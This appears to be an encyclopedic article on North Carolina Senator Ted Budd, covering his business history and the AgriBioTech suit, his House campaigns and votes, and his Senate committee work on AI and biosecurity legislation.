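# Ted Budd: his career in business, the House and the Senate, and his committee work on health security and technology

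## Education, business and the first campaign, to 2016

Theodore Paul "Ted" Budd (born October 21, 1971) is an American businessman and Republican politician who has represented North Carolina in the United States Senate since January 3, 2023. He had never sought public office before 2016. He served three terms in the House of Representatives for the state's 13th congressional district, starting in January 2017. He is now the state's junior senator and will become its senior senator when Thom Tillis, also a Republican, leaves office in January 2027. *Biography*, published by Budd's Senate office, lists his current committees as Armed Services; the Select Committee on Intelligence; Commerce, Science, and Transportation (the Commerce Committee, which handles much technology legislation); Small Business and Entrepreneurship; and the Joint Economic Committee. In 2023 and 2024 he also sat on the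 Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (the HELP Committee), which handles most public health bills.

Much of what a member of Congress can do about a subject depends on committee seats like these. The chamber refers each bill to the committee responsible for its subject, and most bills stop there. The committee's chairman, who comes from the majority party, largely decides which bills get a hearing or a vote. A subcommittee chairman has similar but more limited power and runs the hearings in one area. Members without a chairmanship can still question witnesses and propose changes to a bill while the committee has it. A Congress lasts two years, and if a bill has not become law by the end of it, the bill lapses and its sponsor has to introduce it again.

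### Education and the family businesses

Budd grew up on a cattle and chicken farm in Davie County, near Winston-Salem. He earned a bachelor's degree in business from Appalachian State University in 1994, a master's degree from Dallas Theological Seminary in 1998, and an MBA from Wake Forest University in 2007.

Ted Budd's House office, during his first term, called his seminary degree a "Masters in Leadership", while his Senate office calls it a master's in "Theology and Educational Leadership". Some other accounts call it a Master of Theology, which is a separate qualification. The Biographical Directory of the United States Congress, the official register of members, lists only an M.A., in the copy at Voteview's *BUDD, Theodore Paul (1971-)*. The directory is probably the most reliable of these sources, and an M.A. also fits the wording about leadership better than a Master of Theology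 would.

The family's main company was The Budd Group, which his father, Richard Budd, founded in 1963. It cleans and maintains other organizations' buildings and grounds. According to his House office, Ted Budd worked for the family's janitorial and landscaping business at a young age and learned his work ethic there. He also unloaded delivery trucks for another family firm, Budd Seed, as late as 1994. His adult role in the companies is less clear. His Senate office names no employer for the years between seminary and 2010, although Budd told voters in 2021 that he had spent his "whole life in the business world". INDY Week, a North Carolina newspaper, quoted that line with some scorn.

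Budd is best known in business for owning a gun range. In 2010, according to his Senate office, a friend approached him about buying a bankrupt range in Rural Hall, a small town north of Winston-Salem, so that a local police department could train there. Budd bought it and later opened it to the public. The range, which traded as ProShots when he first ran for Congress, grew into a shop, a training center and an indoor range, according to Digital Dialogue Forum's *Senator Ted Budd (R-NC)*. Budd also trained as a range safety officer. In his campaigns, he cited the business as evidence that he had a practical outlook that career politicians lacked.

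### The AgriBioTech suit

The most disputed part of Ted Budd's business record also involves Budd Seed. AgriBioTech, a seed company based in Henderson, Nevada, bought the firm in 1998 as one of its 34 acquisitions. Richard Budd became AgriBioTech's chief executive in March 1999, when the company was already struggling. Two months later it bought back $23.3 million of convertible debt, which the lenders could have exchanged for shares. AgriBioTech (1999) announced that Richard Budd and members of his family had provided $10 million of the cash as a short-term, unsecured loan.

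Richard Budd had raised the money through a bank loan. Ted Budd's campaign spokesman, Jonathan Felts, told the fact-checking organization PolitiFact that Ted Budd signed as one of 11 "co-makers" of the loan and let his stock serve as collateral (Specht 2021, *McCrory tries to connect Budd family, AgriBioTech settlement, and attack ads*). AgriBioTech repaid the $10 million in June 1999, with $25,234 in interest. That same month, Richard Budd traveled to Wyoming, told farmers that the company was stable and encouraged them to send in their seed, according to The Counter's *A Trump-backed candidate for one of North Carolina's Senate seats*, which summarizes a Washington Post review of the court papers. About 1,200 growers in 39 states delivered seed.

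AgriBioTech filed for bankruptcy on January 25, 2000. The federal government estimated that farmers and others were owed $50 million, while the creditors' lawyers put the unpaid debts above $60 million. In response, Congress created a loan program solely for these growers. Under eCFR's *Emergency Loan for Seed Producers Program* (2000), growers could borrow up to 65% of what the company owed them, interest-free for up to three years.

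US bankruptcy law lets a trustee, who collects money for creditors, recover payments that a failing company made to insiders in the year before it filed. Anthony Schnelling, the trustee in this case, sued on that ground. In January 2005 the bankruptcy judge, Linda Riegle, found that the June 1999 repayment had put Richard Budd ahead of the other creditors, and ordered him and ABT Group LLC, the entity he had set up to make the loan, to pay $14.87 million. Diamond McCarthy, the trustee's law firm, announced the result in *AgriBioTech creditors awarded US$14.87 million against former CEO, loan entity* (2005). The judgment, as the firm described it, did not extend to Ted Budd.

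Ted Budd became a defendant through a different allegation, Schnelling's claim that his father, Richard Budd, had moved millions of dollars in assets to relatives to keep them from creditors. An amended complaint of December 6, 2004 also accused Richard Budd of creating Budd Figure Eight LLC and other companies "with the active concert and participation" of Ted Budd and other family members. A court exhibit listed transfers of about $132,000 each, in shares of Budd Figure Eight, to Ted Budd, his wife and their two children. The North Carolina Democratic Party, an opponent of Budd, publicized these last details in *GOP Senate nominee Ted Budd was part of business scheme* (2022), which reproduced them from a news report less than two weeks before the Senate election. They quote the filing, which is one side's accusation.

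Later in 2005 the parties settled for $7.1 million. The Las Vegas Sun reported that Richard Budd, his family and their entities would pay $6 million and his former law firm the remaining $1.1 million. The agreement ended all the litigation against the family, including the claim against Ted Budd, with no finding against him and no admission of wrongdoing by any defendant.

When the Post revived the matter in August 2021, during Budd's Senate campaign, Felts said that Budd had played no role at AgriBioTech and that the trustee had made "untrue allegations that are typical in that sort of litigation". He declined to say whether any of Budd's personal fortune of as much as $11 million came from the disputed transfers. Budd gave his fullest answer to the Associated Press, in a report WUNC published as *Opponents target Ted Budd, Trump's choice in GOP Senate race* (2021). He said that he had been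 "on the outside looking in", had only wanted to help the family, and had not personally received any assets that would otherwise have gone to farmers. This directly contradicts the trustee's complaint, and the settlement did not resolve the contradiction.

Specht judged it a stretch to say that the Budds made money on the loan. According to Felts, the family passed the repayment on to the bank, lost everything it had invested in AgriBioTech shares, and then owed about $6 million under the settlement. The stronger complaint, which the judge upheld against Richard Budd, concerns who got paid first. The company repaid its chief executive's loan in full seven months before it filed for bankruptcy, while the growers had to go to court to seek payment.

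### The 2016 campaign

A court ruling on racial gerrymandering gave Budd his chance to run for Congress. In February 2016, North Carolina's legislators redrew the state's congressional map after a federal court found that they had improperly used voters' race to draw the 1st and 12th districts. The new 13th district stretched from the northern suburbs of Charlotte to Greensboro and included Budd's home, previously in the 5th. It had no incumbent because George Holding, the Republican who represented the old 13th, chose to run in the 2nd instead. The legislators had also drawn the new district to favor a Republican, as Valencia (2016) noted in *First-Time Candidate Ted Budd Takes 13th District GOP Nomination*, so the winner of the Republican primary would probably win the seat.

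Seventeen Republicans entered the race. The early favorite was Andrew Brock, a state senator from Davie County and the first to announce. The field also included several state representatives and county officials. Budd was almost unknown. Bergeron (2016) recalled in *In 13th District, Budd goes from relative anonymity to political prominence* that an online search for Budd's name shortly after filing closed turned up little besides one magazine article about how he had met his wife.

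Budd had the support of the Club for Growth, a conservative group in Washington that focuses on economic issues, and its political arm spent almost $500,000 on his behalf. (A lower figure of just over $285,000, which also circulates, comes from a newspaper report in mid-May, about three weeks before the vote.) The money bought television time, which most of his rivals could not afford, and the club's commercials presented him as a farmer, a family man and a "home-schooler" who had never run for office. Budd later said that the club had interviewed him in 2016 and asked "a lot of hard questions" about what he believed. His father and his brother Joe each gave Club for Growth Action $25,000 that year, according to the federal records that Specht consulted. Together, their gifts equal about a tenth of what the club spent on the race, though Specht gives only the year in which they were made.

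Budd won the primary on June 7 with 20% of the vote. Bergeron reported the count for the first five:

| Candidate | Home county | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Budd | Davie | 6,308 |
| John Blust | Guilford | 3,293 |
| Hank Henning | Guilford | 3,270 |
| Julia Howard | Davie | 3,230 |
| Matt McCall | Iredell | 2,859 |

Brock did not make the list. Budd won nearly twice as many votes as his closest rival, and his support was spread across the district while his rivals' was mostly local. Blust drew 2,843 of his votes, or 86%, from Guilford County, and Henning's votes were similarly concentrated there. McCall got most of his from Iredell. Budd took 1,685 in Guilford and more than 1,200 in each of the other counties except Rowan, the only one where he finished lower than third. One would expect this pattern if television advertising won him the race, since commercials reach voters in many counties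 and a register of deeds is known mostly in one, but it doesn't prove that. Bergeron noted that many people credited the club's money, but left the cause open.

The result is weaker evidence of how much Republicans wanted Budd in particular. Four in five voters chose someone else. His share implies a total of about 31,500 ballots in a district of some 730,000 people, and the primary was held on a separate date because the new map had come too late for the regular one. Bergeron doubted that a primary on the normal date would have drawn the same candidates, and thought more people would probably have voted. In 2017, according to Carolina Journal, North Carolina lowered the share needed to avoid a runoff between the leading candidates from 40% to 30%. Budd's 20% would have fallen short of either threshold, but the June 2016 primary had no runoff, so he won by finishing first and never had to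 face one Republican opponent head-to-head. The count can't show whether voters who had split among Blust, Henning, Howard and the rest would have united behind one of them in a runoff or preferred Budd.

Budd conceded that he would face a steep "learning curve" in Congress, but said the system was designed for new people to come in. His Democratic opponent was Bruce Davis, a former Guilford County commissioner who had won his own five-way primary by 112 votes. Budd beat him on November 8 with 56.1% of the vote. He had a majority this time, but the result is weak evidence of a personal following because the district was drawn for Budd's party. He took office on January 3, 2017, with a seat on the House Financial Services Committee.

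## Three terms in the House and the 2022 Senate election

Budd sat on the House Financial Services Committee throughout his six years in the House. The committee handles banking, insurance, securities, housing and monetary policy, so public health bills and most technology bills went to other committees. In his first term, when Republicans held the majority, he served on the committee's capital markets subcommittee, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. House Committee on Financial Services*.

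Democrats won the House in 2018, and Budd spent his other two terms in the minority. In both, he served on the House Financial Services Committee's subcommittees on Consumer Protection and Financial Institutions and on Diversity and Inclusion, and on its Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. The committee's *Membership and Organization of the Committee on Financial Services* lists the official rosters for 2019 and 2020, and its *Report on the Activity of the Committee on Financial Services* (2023) lists those for 2021 and 2022. Budd was not the ranking member, the minority party's leader, on any of the three. The committee's chairwoman, Maxine Waters of California, and her fellow Democrats controlled the agenda. In his last term the House referred 894 bills to the committee, which approved 69.

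Budd got one technology bill, the Financial Technology Protection Act, through the House twice. It would have set up a group led by the Treasury secretary to study how terrorists and other criminals use digital currencies and to propose ways to stop them. The House first passed it in September 2018, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. Budd reintroduced it, and the House passed it again in January 2019. The Senate did not vote on it either time.

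### The Task Force on Artificial Intelligence

Waters announced the task force on May 9, 2019, along with a separate one on financial technology. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, chaired the AI group throughout its existence. The group's job was to study algorithms, fraud, digital identity (electronic ways for people to prove who they are) and how financial companies could use AI, according to Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee creates fintech, AI task forces* (2019).

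Budd belonged to the task force almost from the start. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the transcript of its June 26, 2019 hearing, shows that he attended. A committee resolution that October, *Electing Minority Members to the taskforces of the Committee on Financial Services* (2019), named him as one of five Republican members, which probably renewed a place he already had. The task force was originally due to expire in December 2019, but the committee kept extending it, and it held its last hearing in May 2022.

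Under the *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Resolution* (2021), the task force could hold hearings, investigate, and report its findings to the full committee. It could not approve bills, so Budd's seat let him question experts but gave him no direct role in legislation.

The task force held ten hearings over the two Congresses, according to a later count by the House Financial Services Committee. One in December 2019 dealt with AI's effect on capital markets and jobs in finance. The four in Budd's last term covered racial bias in lending and housing algorithms, identity checks that protect privacy, the ethics of AI, and regulators' use of AI.

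Budd attended the ethics hearing on October 13, 2021. Foster asked whether regulators should judge an algorithm only by its inputs and outputs or also require an explanation of how it works. The witnesses mostly wanted some of both. Anthony Gonzalez of Ohio, the ranking member, warned that too much regulation could discourage companies from using AI at all. Barry Loudermilk of Georgia, also a Republican, suggested that developers keep thorough records of everything that goes into an algorithm so that others could trace the source of any bias. The transcript, *Beyond I, Robot* (2022), documents what the task force studied but is weaker evidence of Budd's own views on the subject.

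### Questions on contact tracing

His own views are clearer from the July 8, 2020, hearing on COVID-19. Health officials trace contacts by asking an infected person whom they have met and then warning those people. Several groups were building phone apps to do part of this work. Brian McClendon, who ran one of the projects, explains the method in the hearing transcript, *Exposure Notification and Contact Tracing* (2021). Phones with the app exchange random numbers over Bluetooth when they are close together. A user who tests positive can choose to upload the numbers their phone sent. The other phones download the list, and any phone that finds a match warns its owner.

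The app works only if both people in an encounter have it. If 40% of people install it, and they are evenly spread through the population, both people will have it in about 16% of encounters (0.4 × 0.4). McClendon therefore wanted 60% or 70% of people to use it, and thought employers and universities should encourage this without requiring it.

Budd questioned Ramesh Raskar, a professor at MIT whose foundation also developed tracing software. He first asked for "any credible evidence" that contact tracing had slowed the disease in the countries that used it. Raskar said yes, but added that the data were very early. He said manual tracing worked for small outbreaks but could not keep up with one of this size, and that in some countries 10 to 15% of people had adopted the apps within weeks. That figure does not show whether the apps prevented infections. By McClendon's arithmetic, that level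 of adoption would cover only about one or two encounters in a hundred. Budd's question was a good one, and Raskar offered little evidence in reply, but Budd moved on without pressing the point.

He then turned to surveillance, saying that digital tracing could make many people uncomfortable, especially when it involved large technology companies with "spotty records on privacy". He asked what developers were doing about it. Raskar replied that the software should be open for anyone to inspect, and that its makers should ideally be nonprofits or companies with no related business that could profit from the data.

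In his last question, Budd said he had supported a "robust Federal data privacy standard" to replace the states' differing laws, and asked whether one would help states and consumers. Raskar said it was necessary, but he wanted a rule stricter than the European Union's privacy law, one that would keep even the company behind an app from knowing anything about its users. Budd didn't say how strict his own standard would be, which matters because a single national law can weaken protection in the strictest states as well as extend it elsewhere.

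Loudermilk, then the ranking member, had made the same case for a national law in his opening statement. He also noted that these subjects generally fell under the Energy and Commerce Committee, which planned its own hearing for the next day. It was therefore not obvious how Budd's questions could lead to a bill. Budd did not sit on a committee with real authority over public health until he reached the Senate.

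### Votes and party loyalty

Budd joined the Freedom Caucus, a group of the most conservative House Republicans, and the larger Republican Study Committee. He mostly voted in line with both groups. In May 2017 he voted to repeal central parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance. The House passed the bill 217 to 213, but the effort failed in the Senate that summer. Opponents mainly objected that millions of people would lose their coverage.

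Budd had more success with taxes. His Senate office calls him "a fierce advocate" for the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017, which cut corporate taxes and most people's income taxes. The office credits the law with lowering taxes for nearly all Americans. Critics objected that businesses and people with high incomes gained the most, and that the law would add more than $1 trillion to federal deficits over ten years. In 2019 Budd helped round up votes for the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, which he said would open markets for North Carolina's farmers.

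In 2021 Budd opposed the American Rescue Plan, the $1.9 trillion pandemic relief law, which first passed the House by 219 votes to 212. Republicans generally argued that it cost too much and paid for things that had little to do with the pandemic. Democrats answered that households, schools and local governments still needed the help. He also opposed that year's infrastructure law and the Build Back Better Act, President Biden's larger spending bill.

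Budd's most disputed vote was to reject Pennsylvania's electoral votes, which Biden had won. He cast it on the night of January 6–7, 2021, hours after a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol. He was one of 138 House Republicans who supported the objection, which failed with 282 members against it. Courts had already rejected dozens of lawsuits from Trump and his allies, and critics saw the vote as an attempt to overturn a lawful election.

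Budd also claimed that the For the People Act, a Democratic bill to expand access to voting, would let minors vote. PolitiFact rated this false because the bill only let people under 18 register in advance. Two attempts to amend it to lower the voting age to 16 had failed.

Budd faced a complaint over proxy voting within weeks of the Pennsylvania vote. House members who could not attend because of the pandemic were allowed to authorize a colleague to vote for them. In late February 2021, Budd and about a dozen other Republicans cited the pandemic to vote by proxy while they attended the Conservative Political Action Conference, a large gathering of activists. Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, asked the House Ethics Committee to investigate, arguing that a member well enough to travel to a conference had no pandemic reason to miss votes. An outside group can't compel the committee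 to act on such a request.

Budd sometimes voted against most of his party. In 2022 he was one of 39 House Republicans to vote for the Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act, which raised the fees companies pay the government to review their largest mergers. The bill also made it easier for state attorneys general to keep their antitrust suits in the courts they choose, and supporters hoped it would help them against the biggest technology companies. It became law that December as part of a larger spending bill. In 2021 he was one of 14 Republicans who voted against a measure condemning the military coup in Myanmar.

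### Re-election in 2018 and 2020

Budd's two re-elections look very different:

| Year | Budd | Democratic opponent | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51.5% | Kathy Manning, 45.8% | 5.7 points |
| 2020 | 68.2% | Scott Huffman, 31.8% | 36.4 points |

New district lines probably account for most of the change. In 2018 Budd's district, which legislators had drawn in 2016, included much of Greensboro, a Democratic city. In late 2019, after a state court objected to the 2016 map as a partisan gerrymander, the legislature drew a new one that put Greensboro in the neighboring 6th district and left Budd with more rural and Republican territory. The new map affected the 6th just as much. Its Republican incumbent, Mark Walker, decided not to run again, and Manning won the seat in 2020.

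Besides the change in district lines, the national climate in 2018 also favored Democrats, and Manning was a stronger opponent than Huffman. Two results are not enough to separate the effects of these causes exactly. But because many of the voters were different, the growth of more than 30 points in Budd's lead over two years is weak evidence of how his standing with the same voters changed.

### The Republican primary for the Senate

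Richard Burr, North Carolina's senior Republican senator, had announced in 2016 that he would not seek another term in 2022. Walker entered the race to succeed him in December 2020. Pat McCrory, a former governor and mayor of Charlotte, followed on April 14, 2021. Budd visited Trump at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida club, on April 23 and announced his own campaign five days later. McCrory, who had run for governor three times and was well known across the state, led Walker and Budd by a wide margin in polls that month.

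Trump changed the race on June 5, when he endorsed Budd at the state party's convention in Greenville. His daughter-in-law Lara Trump, whom many Republicans had expected to run, said that she would not and also endorsed Budd. Budd reportedly learned that the endorsement was coming only 15 minutes before Trump took the stage. Trump also mocked McCrory for losing the governor's races of 2008 and 2016. Burr backed McCrory.

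Both rivals stayed in the race. Trump later offered to endorse Walker if he ran for the House instead, in a newly drawn district that favored Republicans. Walker filed to switch races, then changed his mind. The state Supreme Court meanwhile moved the primary back ten weeks, from March 8 to May 17, 2022.

The Club for Growth, whose advertising had helped Budd win his first primary in 2016, supported him again, this time with more than $10 million. Budd did not take part in any of the four primary debates. At the first, in Raleigh, the organizers left an empty podium for him.

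Budd won with 58% of the vote, to McCrory's 25% and Walker's 9%. He finished first in every county except Mecklenburg, where Charlotte is, and lost that one by fewer than 100 votes. McCrory said his political career was over and did not endorse Budd.

Trump's endorsement surely contributed to Budd's turnaround, but the club's advertisements publicized it to voters for months, so it is unclear from the result what either would have achieved alone. Budd won a clear majority of the state's Republican primary vote, whereas he had won his 2016 House primary with 20%.

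### The general election

Budd's Democratic opponent was Cheri Beasley, a former chief justice of the North Carolina Supreme Court. Polls showed him narrowly ahead, and the Senate Leadership Fund, a national Republican group, spent tens of millions of dollars to keep the seat Republican.

Inflation, crime and abortion dominated the campaign. In September 2022 Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina proposed a national ban on most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy, and Budd joined more than 80 other House Republicans in sponsoring the House version. Beasley campaigned for abortion rights. Pandemic preparedness and technology policy were not leading issues, and Budd's work on the AI task force played no visible part in the contest.

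On November 8, Budd beat Beasley by 121,737 votes, receiving 1,905,786 (50.5%) to her 1,784,049 (47.3%). His share of the vote was the smallest for a Republican candidate for that seat since 1998.

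## The Senate health committee and the AI biosecurity bills, 2023–2024

Democrats controlled the Senate throughout the 118th Congress, so Budd began his term in the minority. He sat on the Armed Services, Commerce, HELP, and Small Business and Entrepreneurship committees. His office announced the assignments and his plans for each in *Senator Ted Budd Receives Committee Assignments for 118th Congress*. On HELP, the health committee, he said he would focus on attracting investment to North Carolina, and he did not mention epidemics or AI. The state has several large biotechnology and drug companies and the country's largest research park.

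Budd was the ranking member of the Commerce Committee's subcommittee on tourism, trade and export promotion, according to *Senator Ted Budd Receives Commerce Subcommittee Assignments for 118th Congress*, from his office. He sat on three other Commerce subcommittees, including one on communications and one on consumer protection and data security.

Budd held no leadership position on the Senate health committee. The Congressional Record's *Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Subcommittee Assignments* (2023) lists him as an ordinary member of two subcommittees. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, chaired the subcommittee on employment and workplace safety, and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, chaired the one on primary health and retirement security. Within five months, Budd had introduced biosecurity bills with both of them.

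### HELP's part in health security

HELP writes most of the laws that tell the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) how to prepare for health emergencies. The main one is the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, which Congress passed after Hurricane Katrina and a scare over avian flu. It covers epidemics, natural disasters and attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025), the law put HHS in charge of the federal medical response to emergencies, under an assistant secretary for preparedness and response (ASPR, which is also the abbreviation for the part of HHS this official leads). It also supports the development of vaccines and treatments, a national stockpile of medical supplies, and grants to hospitals and to state and local health departments.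 Every four years HHS must publish a National Health Security Strategy, which sets out the emergencies it expects and how it plans to deal with them.

HELP can create, change or renew these programs, but separate spending bills fund them. A program can continue after its authorization expires if Congress keeps funding it. Many parts of the preparedness law were due to expire in September 2023, so the committee had a renewal bill to write that summer, which gave a new member interested in biosecurity an early chance to work on the law.

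### The two AI bills

Budd and Markey announced two bills on July 18, 2023. Budd sponsored S. 2346, Markey sponsored S. 2399, and each cosponsored the other's bill. In the House, Budd had served on a task force on AI in finance. He now warned that people might use AI to make chemical or biological weapons. In his office's press release, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, he said that the government "must not be caught flat-footed" and should start preparing.

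The full texts are the U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2023), which is Budd's bill, and *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, which is Markey's. Their main requirements were:

| | S. 2346 (Budd) | S. 2399 (Markey) |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | The secretary of HHS | ASPR |
| Task | Write a strategy to prepare for and respond to the misuse of AI | Assess whether advances in AI could be used to develop new pathogens, biological weapons or chemical weapons, and begin work in response |
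| Deadline | 180 days after the bill became law | None |
| Recipient | HELP, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and other responsible committees | None named |

Budd's bill was more specific. It required the secretary to consult AI experts, as well as companies and others developing vaccines and treatments for emergencies. The strategy had to set out HHS's responsibilities, goals and measures of success, identify gaps in what the public health system could do, and explain how to close them. It also had to address the development of biological weapons, the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment, and any other dangers the secretary added.

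Budd's office also mentioned chemical weapons in its summary of S. 2346, but the bill does not name them, so a secretary could have legally left them out of the strategy. The bill also required only one strategy and no updates, a weakness in a fast-changing field. But it would have amended ASPR's duties under existing law to include the responses that the strategy covered, which would have given the document some connection to the government's emergency work.

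Markey's bill would have added a permanent duty to the same law. ASPR would have had to consider deliberate and accidental misuse, including through large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and open-source models, which people can download and run themselves. The bill also suggested, but did not require, that ASPR monitor biological risks that might cause a global catastrophe and summarize its findings in the National Health Security Strategy.

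The text of S. 2399 does not require ASPR to report to Congress, although Budd's office said the bill would have done so. ASPR could have complied without sharing its assessment with Congress, but the committee could have asked for it.

Sen. Edward Markey's office (2023) listed endorsements of the risk assessment bill from the Federation of American Scientists, the Institute for Progress, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023).

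### Duties for the government, none for AI companies

Neither bill would have required AI developers to do anything, such as test their models for dangerous abilities, report the results or limit who could use the models. HHS might have consulted AI companies for Budd's strategy, but they could have declined. AGORA's *S. 2346 (Public Health Response to AI)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, classifies the bill as applying mainly to government, and AGORA classifies S. 2399 the same way.

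Committee jurisdiction explains part of this. A bill that gives HHS a task goes to HELP, while a bill that regulates technology companies is more likely to go to the Commerce Committee. But Budd sat on both committees, so he could have sponsored either kind of bill and voted on it in committee.

There is a reasonable case for starting with the government. In 2023 nobody knew how large the danger was, so new rules could have burdened harmless research or missed the real problem. HHS would also have to treat the victims of a biological attack whether or not AI was involved. The objection is that a strategy does not stop anyone from misusing a model. Markey said in the joint announcement that Americans would suffer for decades unless "we prevent the risks now", but neither bill would have prevented much by itself.

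Markey went further on gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. That same week, he and Eshoo introduced a bill that would have required suppliers to screen their orders so that customers could not use the service to obtain dangerous material. Budd worked with Hickenlooper on a separate bill, the Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act. Hickenlooper's staff said in *Hickenlooper Pandemic Preparedness Legislation Passes Out of Committee* (2023) that the act would let HHS oversee the industry and that the committee's preparedness bill included it. The gene synthesis section of that larger bill directed HHS to update its screening guidance, maintain a list of sequences of concern and help companies that asked for assistance, but it left screening itself as a recommendation.

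### The studies Budd cited

Budd's office cited two studies as evidence of the danger. One, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, concluded that AI could quickly design highly toxic compounds. The work was done on a computer, so it couldn't show that a malicious person could make or use a weapon. The office's release dates the study to 2019, but it appears to be Fabio Urbina and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. The earlier date makes it look as though the government had ignored the warning for four years, when it had had about 16 months to respond.

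The other study, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that chatbots could help people without laboratory training work toward viruses that might cause a pandemic. It did not test whether those people could produce such a virus, or how much the chatbots added to what they could have learned elsewhere.

These were reasons to investigate, as the two bills proposed, but they did not prove that AI had already made an attack easier. Budd said only that the country "may face" such threats. According to Fuller (2025) in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, have since treated the risk as serious enough to need monitoring and mitigation. They have also begun a further study, *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence*.

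### The AI study in the preparedness bill

The Senate referred both bills to the HELP Committee, the last action LegiList lists for either. But a version of Markey's proposal was already in a larger bill.

On the day of the joint announcement, four other members of the committee introduced the U.S. Senate's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023), S. 2333, to renew the 2006 law. They were Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat; Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican; Bernie Sanders of Vermont, the committee's chairman; and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, its senior Republican. Section 407 called for a study of AI's threats to health security. The bill included this section from the start, so Budd and Markey did not need a committee vote to add it. Two days later, Sen. Edward Markey's office (2023) said the language drew on the risk assessment bill he had introduced with Budd.

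Section 407 gave HHS 45 days from enactment to seek a contract with the National Academies for the study. The Academies had two years from the date of the contract to report to HELP and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. HHS then had one more year to tell the same committees what it had done about the risks.

Unlike S. 2399, section 407 would have assigned the work to outside experts instead of ASPR, ensured that Congress received the results, and covered radiological and nuclear threats. The study also had to describe what each part of HHS was responsible for, find the gaps and recommend improvements. These requirements resemble Budd's own bill, though Markey's office credited only S. 2399. Section 407 did not, however, require HHS to produce a strategy with measurable goals.

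The bill would also have taken much longer than S. 2346 to produce results. If it had become law at the end of September 2023 and HHS had signed the contract 45 days later, the Academies' report would have been due in November 2025 and the HHS report in November 2026. Under S. 2346, with the same starting date, HHS would have had to give Congress a strategy by late March 2024. An independent study would probably have been better researched, but Congress would have waited about three years for an account of what the government was doing about AI.

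### Budd's amendments and his vote

HELP considered the preparedness bill on July 20, 2023. It adopted two amendments that day, and Budd was a sponsor of both.

Budd offered the first amendment with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. It dealt with the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's reserve of vaccines, medicines and protective equipment, and put into effect some recommendations from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. As filed, *Budd Amendment #1* required the Department of Health and Human Services to rank its goals for the stockpile and choose how to measure whether it met them. His AI bill had included a similar requirement.

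The second, with Hickenlooper, a Democrat, would have set up an emerging pathogens program at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hickenlooper argued that a dedicated team could evaluate new vaccines and treatments faster in a pandemic, and said that the FDA had asked Congress for this authority. Cassidy, the committee's senior Republican, spoke against it. He pointed out that the agency already had an office for emerging threats and doubted that it needed a new law, according to States Newsroom's *Preparation for pandemics, natural disasters updated in bill passed by U.S. Senate* (2023).

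The committee rejected a third amendment, which Budd proposed with Mike Braun, an Indiana Republican. It would have stopped the HHS secretary from declaring a public health emergency over gun violence. Such a declaration gives the secretary extra powers temporarily. The proposal fits Budd's background as the owner of a gun range, but it had little to do with pandemics or biological weapons.

The committee then approved the whole bill 17 to 3. According to the AAMC, an association of medical schools and teaching hospitals, the three opponents were Braun, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Tommy Tuberville of Alabama. Markwayne Mullin of Oklahoma voted "present". All four are Republicans. Subcommittee rosters from that February show 21 senators on the committee, and these votes account for all of them, so Budd must have been one of the 17 in favor.

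His reasons can only be inferred. The bill now included his two amendments, the gene synthesis provisions and the AI study, so it contained more of his work than most members'. These probably mattered more to him than losing the amendment on gun violence. Braun, his partner on that amendment, may have found the loss harder to accept.

### What became of the bills

The preparedness bill reached the Senate's calendar on September 6, 2023, and LegiScan's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023) records no later action. The House was working on two narrower bills, which its Energy and Commerce Committee had approved on party-line votes. The main dispute was over how much a renewal should cover. HELP's bill included measures against drug shortages, for example, which the Republican leaders of the House committee considered a separate subject. Many provisions of the old law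 expired that September, though Congress kept funding several of the programs.

Budd had another opportunity to take up AI and biosecurity on November 8, 2023, when Markey's subcommittee held a hearing on AI in health care. In testimony published as *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged senators to give high priority to the most serious biological risks from AI. The committee's transcript, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (2023), lists nine senators as present, but not Budd. Seven other members of the 17-person subcommittee are missing from the list, and senators often have several meetings at once, so his absence from it is only weak evidence about his interest in the subject.

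The preparedness law came close to renewal in December 2024, when the first version of a bill to keep the government open included a compromise that drew on the House and Senate proposals. Axios (2024) reported that House Republicans then replaced that version with a shorter bill that only extended expiring health programs, dropping the renewal and other items. S. 2333, S. 2346 and S. 2399 all lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Other members have continued to propose preparedness legislation, most recently a House bill from November 2026, which its sponsors announced in *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026).

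The National Academies published a study of AI and biological threats in March 2025. They carried it out because of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as they explain, and not because of section 407. The study was limited to specialized AI tools for biological design and the data used to train them, whereas section 407 also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear threats and HHS's readiness to deal with them. Budd reintroduced his strategy bill in February 2025, after leaving HELP.

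## New committees and a technology chairmanship, 2025–2026

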